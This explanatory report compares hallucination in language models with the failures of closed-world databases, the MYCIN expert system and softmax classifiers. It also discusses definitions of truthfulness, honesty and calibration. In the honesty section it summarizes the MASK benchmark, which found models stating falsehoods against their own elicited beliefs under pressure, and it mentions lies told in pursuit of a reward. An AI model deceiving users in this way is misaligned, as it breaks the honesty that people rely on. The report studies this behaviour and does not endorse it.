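# Open-Ended Generation and Truthfulness: How Language Models Differ from Databases, Expert Systems and Classifiers

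## Four meanings of "closed", and the difference between an error and a fabrication

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. People use it to answer questions, summarize documents, write code and hold conversations. Some of the text it produces is false but plausible, and researchers usually call this "hallucination". Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who received a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent court cases.

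A database stores records and returns the ones that match a query. An expert system applies rules written by people to stated facts. A classifier has learned to sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". All three of these older systems can give wrong answers, but each can return only the kind of answer its designers provided for, while a language model can return any text. People often describe this difference by calling the older systems "closed" and language models "open". Both words have several meanings, and arguments about fabrication often shift from one meaning to another.

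### One birthday, four systems

Suppose someone asks a system for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, but the system has no access to any record of it.

If you look up a name that isn't in a database of names and birthdays, the database returns an empty result. It returns a wrong date only if it contains a wrong date.

A rule-based program can do slightly more. If it contains a rule that twins share a birthday and a record of one twin's birthday, it can derive the other's, even though nobody typed it in. The answer will be wrong if the twins were born on either side of midnight, because the rule doesn't hold for them. If no rule applies, the program prints whatever message its programmer wrote for that case.

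A classifier with 365 categories, one for each date, computes a score for every date and returns the highest. It returns a date for Kalai, for a stranger and for a blank form, unless its designers added an "unknown" category. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. All of its outputs would be valid dates, but nearly all would be wrong.

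In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model could also have produced "I don't know", a short biography or a recipe, since nothing in its construction excludes any of these.

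The three different dates come from the way such a program writes. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes this as sampling possible next words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

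p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

A language model can pick its next token in several ways, none of which involves looking anything up. A University of Washington lecture compares them on the opening words "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most probable token gives "the capital of France". Sampling from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities occasionally lets in a very unlikely one, and the lecture's joke example continues "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise is to sample only from the most probable tokens, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability, which in the lecture produces a remark about the city's architecture. If a model is asked for someone's birthday, any method with a random element can give a different date on each attempt, while always taking the top token gives the same date each time, which may be wrong.

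Kalai and Vempala point out that the same probabilities can serve two purposes, using the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard does well to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that. If a program composes the whole sentence unprompted, with a name, a restaurant and a day, the sentence is just as typical of human writing but almost certainly false.

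### Four things that "closed" can mean

In logic, "closed" refers to the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter formalized in 1978. Under this assumption, anything a knowledge base does not state or imply counts as false. For example, if a company's staff table lists every employee, a person missing from it is not an employee. Under the open-world assumption, the same gap would mean only that the answer is unknown. Which assumption is appropriate depends on the table. If a table of birthdays has no date for Kalai, his birthday is simply unknown. A system can follow the closed-world assumption and still have infinitely many possible outputs. A program that holds the rules of addition, for instance, can print the sum of any two whole numbers while treating every equation it cannot derive as false.

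Often, though, people call a system closed because its output set is closed, meaning that everything it can output is on a finite list fixed in advance. The classifier with 365 dates has a closed output set. So does a classifier that labels photographs "cat" or "dog", but its inputs are open, so it will give a photograph of a truck one of those two labels. A language model has an open output space, which is too large to list and in which most of the plausible candidates may be false.

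A task can also be closed because people judge the result only against a supplied document or data set. Researchers call this kind of source-bounded task "closed-domain". Kalai and Vempala use the term for translation and summarization, as opposed to "open-domain" questions about the world. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, give an example in which a user asks for a summary of a passage about a friend named Hill, and the model calls the friend Lucas. A reader can catch the mistake using only the passage. The model could still introduce a name from outside the passage because its output space was open.

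The last meaning comes from machine learning. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Xu (2025) uses "Closed World" for a situation in which test cases follow the same distribution as the training data, so that what a system learned from old cases carries over to new ones. Xu notes in a footnote that this is not the closed-world assumption of logic. In Xu's "Open World", a system must cope with unbounded space, time and tasks, and the paper's claim that hallucination is inevitable applies only there. A closed world in this sense can still contain cases the model has never seen, and the model may still output any text. For example, no training set contains every sum, but the world is closed if the test sums follow the same distribution as the training sums. Kalai and Vempala study a language model in such a setting. Its training documents come from a single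 unchanging distribution and contain no falsehoods, but it can output any string of text.

So the sentence "closed systems do not fabricate" has at least four readings. Evidence for one reading, such as a finding that models make fewer mistakes when they summarize a supplied article, does not show that a fixed list of outputs or the closed-world assumption would help.

### Errors, fabrications, false sources and old news

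An error is any output that does not count as correct. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use this broad definition. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and the errors include misspellings and wrong counts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer, 1, could be found from the word itself.

A fabrication is narrower than an error. It is a specific, plausible and false statement that nothing in the system's data or source supports. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The answers included "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All were wrong; one correct answer is the Production Guild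 of Great Britain. A reply that the letters probably name some organization would have been too vague to count as a fabrication, and a string of random letters would not have been plausible. The miscount of Ds is harder to classify. Kalai and Vempala note that many people treat mistakes about things one can work out by rule as failures of reasoning or arithmetic, not as hallucinations.

Fabrication differs from two other kinds of false statement. The first is an error repeated from a source. If a clerk enters 7 March for someone whose birthday is 8 March, the database will return 7 March, and a language model that learned from web pages with the same mistake may repeat it too. The second is outdated information. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics,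 although Paris has since held them. The answer is false but consistent with the model's training data. Xu also distinguishes outdated knowledge from hallucination.

Definitions of hallucination differ. OpenAI's post defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which covers the Tokyo answer. Bang and colleagues reject that definition and define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input. They do not count a false statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, study "confabulations", which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed change the answer. They distinguish these from consistent mistakes learned from bad data, lies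 in pursuit of a reward and failures of reasoning, and consider it unhelpful to group them all together.

Separating errors from fabrications helps in deciding how to fix them. Correcting a record fixes a false entry, and updating it fixes an old one, but "Perfect Guard Group Buy" has no record behind it to correct. Making the distinction requires knowing what the training data supports, and outsiders can rarely inspect that data. Bang and colleagues build their test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same test, acknowledges that disagreement with Wikipedia is only a proxy for disagreement with the training data, and an imperfect one for long answers.

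### Three hard cases

A model that guesses "10 September" for an unknown birthday has, as OpenAI notes, a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A lucky guess is true, so it is neither an error nor a fabrication, even though the model produced it the same way as the wrong guesses. In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. Under their definition, only the wrong answers are confabulations. Counting fabrications therefore understates how much a model guesses. The difference is tiny for birthdays, but about half of all blind guesses on yes-or-no questions will be true.

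In source-bounded tasks, the equivalent of a lucky guess is a true answer that disagrees with the supplied source. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When a user asks where the Olympics took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues call this answer hallucinated although it is true. It is simpler to call it unfaithful, meaning that it disagrees with the source, but not a fabrication.

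The second case is a real author with an imaginary work. Kalai and colleagues also asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, with Harvard and 2005, and Llama gave a third, with MIT and 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. Yet Kalai exists, did write a dissertation, and works on topics much like these. The models fabricated the link between the person and the title. Because a text can be true in nearly every detail and still contain a fabrication, a judge has to check an answer claim by claim.

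Fiction is full of sentences that are false of the real world, but they don't misinform a user who asked for a story. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by judging output against a stated reference world. The evaluator must specify what counts as true, which part of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two disagree. Every claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The paper's example is a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not.

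A fictional subject does not excuse every invented detail, however. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model has a retrieved document explaining that Freedonia is a country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers "Freedstadt" and adds a population of two million. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false, since the user did not ask for a story, and the population as unknown. Zhang and colleagues would count the population as a hallucination, because they count all unverifiable content that way to keep their standard clear, though they admit that this includes harmless things such as an idea for a research paper. Their rule is close to the closed-world assumption, with a reference library in place of the knowledge base, while the rule of Liu and colleagues is close to the open-world one. This report follows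 Liu and colleagues in requiring a fabrication to be false, so it does not count an invented detail that nobody can check.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Evans and colleagues, sets out both ideas in logical notation, along with a third property:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
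- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. One that is honest but deluded will state falsehoods in good faith. (Usage varies: Kalai and Vempala, citing the same paper, write "truthfulness" where it has "honesty".)

It is hard to say what it means for a program to believe something. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a working test. Researchers ask a model a factual question several times without pressure, and if the answers agree, they treat the answer as the model's belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and check whether what it says departs from that belief. Of the 30 then-current models tested, none was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models with more training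 compute held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The test depends on consistent answers, however, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no workable definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

Kalai's birthday is a hard case for both approaches. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, so by Ren and colleagues' test it probably had no belief about the date, and they do not count such cases as lies. Under the definition in *Truthful AI*, however, stating a date without believing it is a failure of honesty. The answers were clearly untruthful, since all three dates were wrong. *Truthful AI* recommends truthfulness as the main standard partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first settling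 what goes on inside the machine. Whether a statement is a fabrication likewise depends on its truth and support, and can be judged without a theory of machine belief.

### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and the frequencies that occur. The statistician Philip Dawid's standard illustration is a weather forecaster. On days with a forecast of 30% rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala observe that a forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is calibrated but useless. Calibration also doesn't make individual statements true. A model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is calibrated, but if it states one date as the answer, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

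Whether a model is calibrated also depends on which probabilities one means. Kalai and Vempala point out that very simple language models that predict each word from the previous two are calibrated about the next word, yet mostly write gibberish. They instead define calibration over whole pieces of information. Under their definition, the claims that a model generates with a given probability should, on average, appear in real text at that same rate.

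Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Most of the formal work counts this as a valid output, so a program that always abstains makes no errors. *Truthful AI* likewise notes that a silent system is trivially truthful, and it borrows the terms soundness and completeness from logic to describe what else one would want. Soundness corresponds to stating only truths, and completeness, as used here, to stating every truth that someone asks for.

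Researchers measure the second goal by coverage, the share of questions a system answers. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Abstains | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The two have about the same amount of knowledge, measured by the share of all questions they answer correctly. But the first answers 48% of the questions and gets nearly half of those right, while the second answers 99% and gets about a quarter right.

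Xu objects to pushing abstention so far that a machine answers only what it has memorized, "like a traditional database searching program". Xu's example is a system that has been given "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" and still replies "I don't know" to 1\*2. The objection is fair against a lookup table, but it doesn't apply to a rule-based program, which would substitute 1 for x, get 1+1, and return 2 without having learned anything from examples.

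## What databases and expert systems guarantee, and where the guarantee ends

A rule-based program and a database both return what follows from their contents. It is less obvious what they should return when nothing follows. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published as a book chapter in 1978) compares two approaches to this case, the open-world and closed-world assumptions.

### Two ways to read a missing row

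Reiter defined the open-world and closed-world assumptions in terms of proof. An open-world system gives only the answers it can prove from its database, while a closed-world system also treats any positive ground fact it cannot prove as false. A ground fact is about particular named things, such as "flight 101 goes from Vancouver to New York".

Suppose an airline's database holds three direct flights:

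| Flight | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Vancouver | New York |
| 203 | Toronto | Vancouver |
| 310 | Boston | Los Angeles |

The database also holds one of Reiter's example rules, that every flight from Boston to Los Angeles serves a meal. The airline flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago too, but a clerk forgot to enter that flight.

| Question | Open-world answer | Closed-world answer | Truth |
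|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a direct flight from Vancouver to New York? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does flight 310 serve a meal? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is there a direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow? | unknown | no | no |
| Is there a direct flight from Vancouver to Chicago? | unknown | no | yes |

The program can prove that flight 310 serves a meal by applying the rule to the row, even though nobody stored that fact. It reaches the "no" for Moscow and the "no" for Chicago in the same way. The first is right and the second is wrong, but the table contains nothing that distinguishes them. Reiter stated that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* uses Vancouver and Chicago to show what happens without that knowledge. If nobody knows whether an airline flies that route, the row is missing and the program answers "no".

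People accept this risk because most facts are negative. Reiter's report has a table of four teachers, three students and four teaching pairs. If a user asks who does not teach student B, an open-world system returns nobody, because it cannot prove that any teacher does not teach B. A closed-world system returns teachers c and d, as most readers of the table would. To get such answers from an open-world system, someone would also have to enter the eight pairs who do not work together. An airline would need a row for every pair of cities it does not connect.

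In symbols, a closed-world system reasons from an enlarged database:

DB ∪ {¬P(t) : DB ⊬ P(t)}

Here P(t) is any ground fact, ¬ means "not", and ⊬ means "does not prove". Reiter showed that, as long as the enlarged database is consistent, atomic queries have the same answers under the open-world and closed-world assumptions. These queries ask only which things stand in one stored relation, such as which flights leave Vancouver. Both assumptions require a proof for each answer, and this requirement prevents a database from inventing a flight to Moscow. The closed-world assumption is riskier than the proof requirement because it adds statements, all of them negative, that the stored data doesn't prove by itself.

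### When the assumption contradicts the data

Suppose the staff know that the Chicago flight leaves from either Vancouver (A) or Toronto (B), but not which, so they enter the single statement "A or B". Neither A nor B follows from the database, so the closed-world assumption adds "not A" and "not B", which together contradict "A or B". Reiter gave an example of this form. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program reasoning from the enlarged database could prove that the airline flies to Moscow, or anything else it can express. The open-world assumption avoids this contradiction. The system returns an indefinite answer, which Reiter writes as A + B, meaning that one or the other holds but the data are not enough to determine which.

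Under the closed-world assumption, every fact a database cannot prove is treated as false. This can cause a contradiction. If a database holds only "A or B", it can prove neither A nor B, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the stored statement. Reiter showed that a consistent database avoids this problem if it contains only Horn clauses, which have at most one positive statement each. A Horn clause can be a plain fact, a rule with a single conclusion ("if A and B, then C") or a prohibition ("not both A and B"). In a world where exactly the provable facts are true, every rule holds, because if its conditions are provable, so is its conclusion. Every prohibition holds too, because a database that could prove both A and B while prohibiting the pair would already be inconsistent. All the clauses can therefore be true while every unprovable fact is false.

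The Horn condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. A database that holds both "A or B" and A is not Horn but stays consistent, and Reiter knew of no condition that was both sufficient and necessary. The Horn restriction also prevents the staff from recording that the flight leaves from one of two cities when they don't know which. If they leave the matter out, the system will conclude that it leaves from neither.

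### Negation as failure

A program cannot consult a list of everything unprovable, so it has to search. Many logic programs use the rule from Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) and conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Asked whether there is a flight from Vancouver to Moscow, the program checks the rows, finds no match and no rule that could supply one, and returns "no".

Clark showed that this procedure yields only conclusions that follow from a "completed" database, which reads each list of sufficient conditions as exhaustive. Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, write this out. If the rules for a fact a are a ← b₁, …, a ← bₙ, the completion is

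a ↔ b₁ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

so that a holds if and only if at least one of the conditions does. Applied to the airline, the rule "a flight from Boston to Los Angeles serves a meal" becomes "a flight serves a meal if and only if it goes from Boston to Los Angeles". The program will then deny that flight 101 serves a meal, although whoever wrote the rule may have had no opinion about flight 101.

The search can also fail to finish. Suppose someone adds the rule that one city is connected to another if the second is connected to the first. To prove that Vancouver is connected to Chicago, a simple program tries to prove that Chicago is connected to Vancouver, which leads back to the original question, and the program loops forever. No proof exists, so the connection is false under the closed-world assumption, but the program never returns that answer.

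A "no" reached in this way is also provisional. Under the complete knowledge assumption, unlike in ordinary deduction, new premises can invalidate an old conclusion, as Poole and Mackworth note. Once the clerk enters the Chicago flight, the same question gets a "yes".

### Certain answers

Database theorists have a stricter standard for data with known gaps. They treat an incomplete database D as standing for a set of possible complete databases, written ⟦D⟧, and accept an answer to a query Q only if it appears in the result for every one of them:

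cert(Q, D) = ⋂ {Q(D′) : D′ ∈ ⟦D⟧}

Suppose flight 415 leaves Vancouver and its destination is blank, but the staff know it is either Montreal or Calgary. There are then two possible complete databases, one for each destination. Flight 415 is a certain answer to "Which flights leave Vancouver?" because it appears in the results from both. It is not a certain answer to "Which flights go from Vancouver to Calgary?" because it appears in the results from only one. The answer to "Is there a flight from Vancouver to Montreal or Calgary?" is certainly yes. These answers are consistent because nobody has assumed that either destination is false.

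People still have to decide which complete databases the formula should include. If the only gap is the blank destination, neither possible database has a flight to Moscow, so the answer "no" is certain. But if whole rows may be missing, some possible databases do contain such a flight, and "no" is no longer certain.

This caution is expensive to compute. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*, consider a procedure that assigns each statement 1 for "known true", 0 for "known false" or ½ for "unknown". They call it logically sound if it assigns 1 only to statements that the knowledge base implies, and 0 only to statements whose negation it implies. They call it logically complete if it also finds all such cases. (This is completeness of an inference procedure, not of a database.)

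A simple version of the procedure computes "not A" as 1 minus the value of A, "A and B" as the lower of the two values, and "A or B" as the higher. For the knowledge bases De Giacomo and Levesque study, it is sound, meaning it never asserts anything false, but it is not complete, so it sometimes abstains needlessly. For example, "Flight 415 goes to Calgary or it does not" must be true, but it gets ½ because each half is unknown. Removing all the needless abstentions is much harder. Even if the only gaps are individual unknown facts, no known method answers every question correctly and is fast in all cases, and once questions can use "all" and "some", no general method exists. De Giacomo and Levesque therefore limit the form of the questions.

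### Declaring part of a database complete

Large public knowledge bases such as Wikidata have gaps nearly everywhere. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains that they can never return "no" under the open-world assumption, which treats missing facts as unknown, and return it far too often under the closed-world assumption, which treats missing facts as false. An intermediate policy is to declare particular parts complete and treat missing facts as false only there.

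They compare the actual knowledge base K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, that contains every true statement about the domain. For a pattern σ, such as "all the people whom Marie Curie advised", K is complete if

σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

If a curator asserts that the list of Curie's advisees is complete, the system can infer that she did not advise the physicist Louis de Broglie, since he isn't on it. The system can still treat her list of awards as possibly incomplete. That would be wise in the survey's example, which includes only two of the 37 awards the survey says she won and omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

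Instead of individual assertions, some systems use the partial completeness assumption, a general rule that if a knowledge base lists at least one value for a property, it lists them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true, but it fails in their example, where the only citizenship listed for Curie is Polish. The rule would wrongly imply that she was never a French citizen.

Researchers have also trained systems to predict which parts of a database are complete, using signs such as the length of a person's Wikipedia page or whether a list has stopped growing. A method combining such signs scored at least 90% on the F1 measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for every one of the ten properties tested except spouses. These predictions can show curators where to look for gaps. But a "no" based on such a prediction is also a prediction, so the logical guarantee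 no longer covers it.

An assertion of completeness also needs a clearly defined property. The survey gives Albert Einstein's hobbies as an example of a property that isn't clearly defined. He played the violin, but whether going for walks or eating chocolate counts as a hobby is a matter of taste, so no list could be complete.

### What the guarantee covers

A sound database system guarantees that its answers follow from its contents, but not that the answers are true. For an answer to be true, the stored facts and rules behind it must be correct, and if the answer is negative, the relevant part of the database must also be complete.

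Some positive answers also imply a negative claim. Razniewski and colleagues mention a query for the astronomer who discovered the most planets. If the right person is missing from the data, the system returns someone else. Every stored fact behind that answer may be correct, but the answer falsely implies that nobody discovered more. Counts and questions containing "only" or "all" have the same weakness.

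Checks on new entries catch some bad data. Reiter noted that a closed-world system needs no negative facts to answer questions but does need them to protect its contents. For example, a rule that no flight departs from and arrives at the same city will block a row with Toronto in both columns, but it will not block a flight to Montreal that a clerk has entered as a flight to Calgary.

The designers also decide in advance what each answer means. The row "101, Vancouver, New York" is neither true nor false until someone decides that the columns stand for a flight number, an origin and a destination, and that the table covers only direct flights. A passenger who takes the "no" for Moscow to mean "you can't get there with this airline" has misread a correct answer. No designer has linked each of a language model's possible sentences to a record.

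Whether the false "no" about Chicago counts as a fabrication depends on whether someone had good reason to assume that the table lists every flight. The "no" is specific, plausible and false, and it rests on that assumption because no row supports it. If the assumption was well founded, the mistake is like a clerk's wrong date, and correcting the data fixes it. If nobody checked whether the table was complete, the "no" has no real support and comes close to a fabrication. The same doubt applies to a "no" when a language model has written the database query, or when a document search finds nothing. Even then, the closed-world assumption can produce only false denials, not a made-up flight number.

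### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

Expert systems apply the same kind of reasoning to rules that are usually but not always right. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked the physician questions about the patient, accepted single words or standard phrases as answers, and then recommended antibiotics. It held about 500 rules and a list of 120 organisms, so its set of possible outputs was closed, but it was also large. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book on the project by its developers, estimates that if MYCIN picked six organisms to treat in each case, it could choose among about a billion combinations.

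MYCIN worked backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules that could establish the goal, then used their conditions to determine which questions it needed to ask. Some rules were definitions, such as "if the patient is male, the patient is not pregnant". Most had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that modified the strength of the inference, as *Details of the Consultation System* explains.

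One rule concerned *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive bacterium that resists most common antibiotics. If MYCIN was already considering *Pseudomonas* and the patient had a skin lesion called ecthyma gangrenosum, the rule strengthened the case for *Pseudomonas*. With made-up numbers, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Earlier rules have given *Pseudomonas* a certainty of 0.4, and the physician reports the lesion with certainty 1.
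2. MYCIN takes the lower value, 0.4, as the certainty of the rule's conditions. This exceeds 0.2, the threshold below which MYCIN ignored a rule.
3. If the rule's own factor is 0.5, it contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
4. MYCIN combines two positive values X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), so the new certainty is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

These numbers do not behave like probabilities, although they look like them. Ten rules that each contribute 0.1 bring the total to 0.65, and ten that each contribute 0.3 bring it to 0.97. If several rules respond to the same evidence, MYCIN counts that evidence repeatedly unless the rule writers corrected for it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's developers, describes this rapid climb toward 1 but reports that it never became a serious problem for infectious diseases.

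Another flaw did cause wrong conclusions. Until about 1977, MYCIN combined the evidence for a hypothesis and the evidence against it separately, then subtracted the second score from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might produce a score of 0.999, and a single opposing rule with a score of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. The developers changed the formula so that the same evidence gives about 0.99.

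The original theory related a certainty factor to the probability of a hypothesis h before and after seeing evidence e:

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

A factor of 0.5 can therefore mean a rise in probability from 1% to about 50%, or from 50% to 75%. In practice, experts' numbers also reflected the danger of missing an infection, and the developers came to see the factor as a measure of importance more than probability. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended overcoming many of these limitations with belief networks, which are similar in form but follow probability theory.

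MYCIN's guarantee was weaker than a database's. Its conclusions followed from its rules and arithmetic, but they could be false even if every fact the physician entered was correct, because the evidence in a rule only suggested its conclusion. The developers also considered it impossible to guarantee that the rules were correct or complete.

### The 1979 evaluation

How well such a system performs therefore has to be tested by experiment. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods choose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. The cases had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually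 received, making ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They did not know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases missing a treatable pathogen |
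|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, though only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. With only ten cases, that lead means little, but the result does show that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists. Some of its 28 unacceptable ratings reflect differences in judgment rather than plain errors. In the three cases where it failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, while many or most of the evaluators wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. In one of these cases, the evaluators split four to four.

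The test used the kind of case MYCIN was built for, and a person prepared the summaries. The developers intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its infectious disease knowledge in 1978.

### Outside the intended domain

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described a case outside MYCIN's scope. If a user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended, because nobody had treated the diarrhea. McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognize their own limitations.

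MYCIN handled bacteria missing from its vocabulary differently. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and McCarthy reports that the program responded to new bacteria with the message "unrecognized response". This was inconvenient but safe. Cholera was more dangerous because MYCIN accepted the name of the bacterium and had rules that applied to it. The fixed vocabulary screened out unfamiliar words, but it didn't stop MYCIN from applying its rules to a familiar word in an unfamiliar situation.

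One more rule might not have fixed the problem. McCarthy points out that MYCIN's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness or death. A rule that a patient may die before a drug works would have needed concepts the program lacked. MYCIN's developers advised using such systems only for problems that fit in a "closed world". By this they meant a bounded vocabulary that covers everything relevant to the problem, not Reiter's closed-world assumption.

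Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. When McCarthy asked whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some saw no objection if someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was unusable outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that the second group underrated doctors, who would presumably know that cholera patients need more than an antibiotic.

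### Is a confident wrong diagnosis a fabrication?

Suppose MYCIN names the wrong organism with a certainty of 0.97. The diagnosis is specific, plausible and false, but it is not a fabrication, because rules and reported facts support it. It is also not a confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues use the term, because MYCIN has no random element and always gives the same diagnosis for the same facts. The degree of certainty is easier to criticize. If the 0.97 came from ten weak rules that all responded to one finding, that finding slightly supports the diagnosis but hardly justifies such a high certainty.

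The cholera advice resembles the missing Chicago flight. MYCIN's rules supported giving tetracycline, but the only support for giving nothing else was that no rule called for another treatment. The reader had to assume that the rules covered everything the patient needed. That assumption was false for cholera, which made the advice wrong. The physician could also have found the gap by asking MYCIN to explain its reasoning, since none of the rules it displayed would have dealt with the diarrhea.

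## Classifiers: learned systems that must choose from a fixed list

People wrote MYCIN's rules, so a physician could ask which rules led to a diagnosis. A classifier instead learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of photographs that people have marked "cat", "dog" or "rabbit". It can choose only from a fixed list of labels, but nobody has written down what counts as support for each one.

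### From scores to probabilities

A typical classifier computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. If zₖ is the score for label k, then

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Here is the calculation for a photograph of a cat, with made-up scores:

| Label | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
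| dog | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| rabbit | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The probabilities sum to one whatever the photograph shows, because the formula divides by the total. Suppose a photograph of an airplane gets scores of −3, −6 and −7. These scores are all low, but softmax depends only on the gaps between them, which are the same as before, so the classifier again returns "cat" with 93.6%. That probability is relative only to "dog" and "rabbit", because "none of these" is not an option.

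Real classifiers make this mistake because of what they learn. Li, Lu and colleagues explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that training a network to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what separates both from airplanes. If an airplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog. In one test, they trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far each image's internal features lay from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random unknown image as stranger than a random known one, so guessing would score 0.5.

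### Inputs from outside the list

Open-set recognition means labelling inputs from known classes correctly while detecting inputs from classes that were absent in training. Out-of-distribution detection is broader and flags any input from a different distribution than the training data. A cartoon of a cat is out of distribution for a classifier trained on photographs, but "cat" is still the right label, so a system that rejects the cartoon fails to give the correct label.

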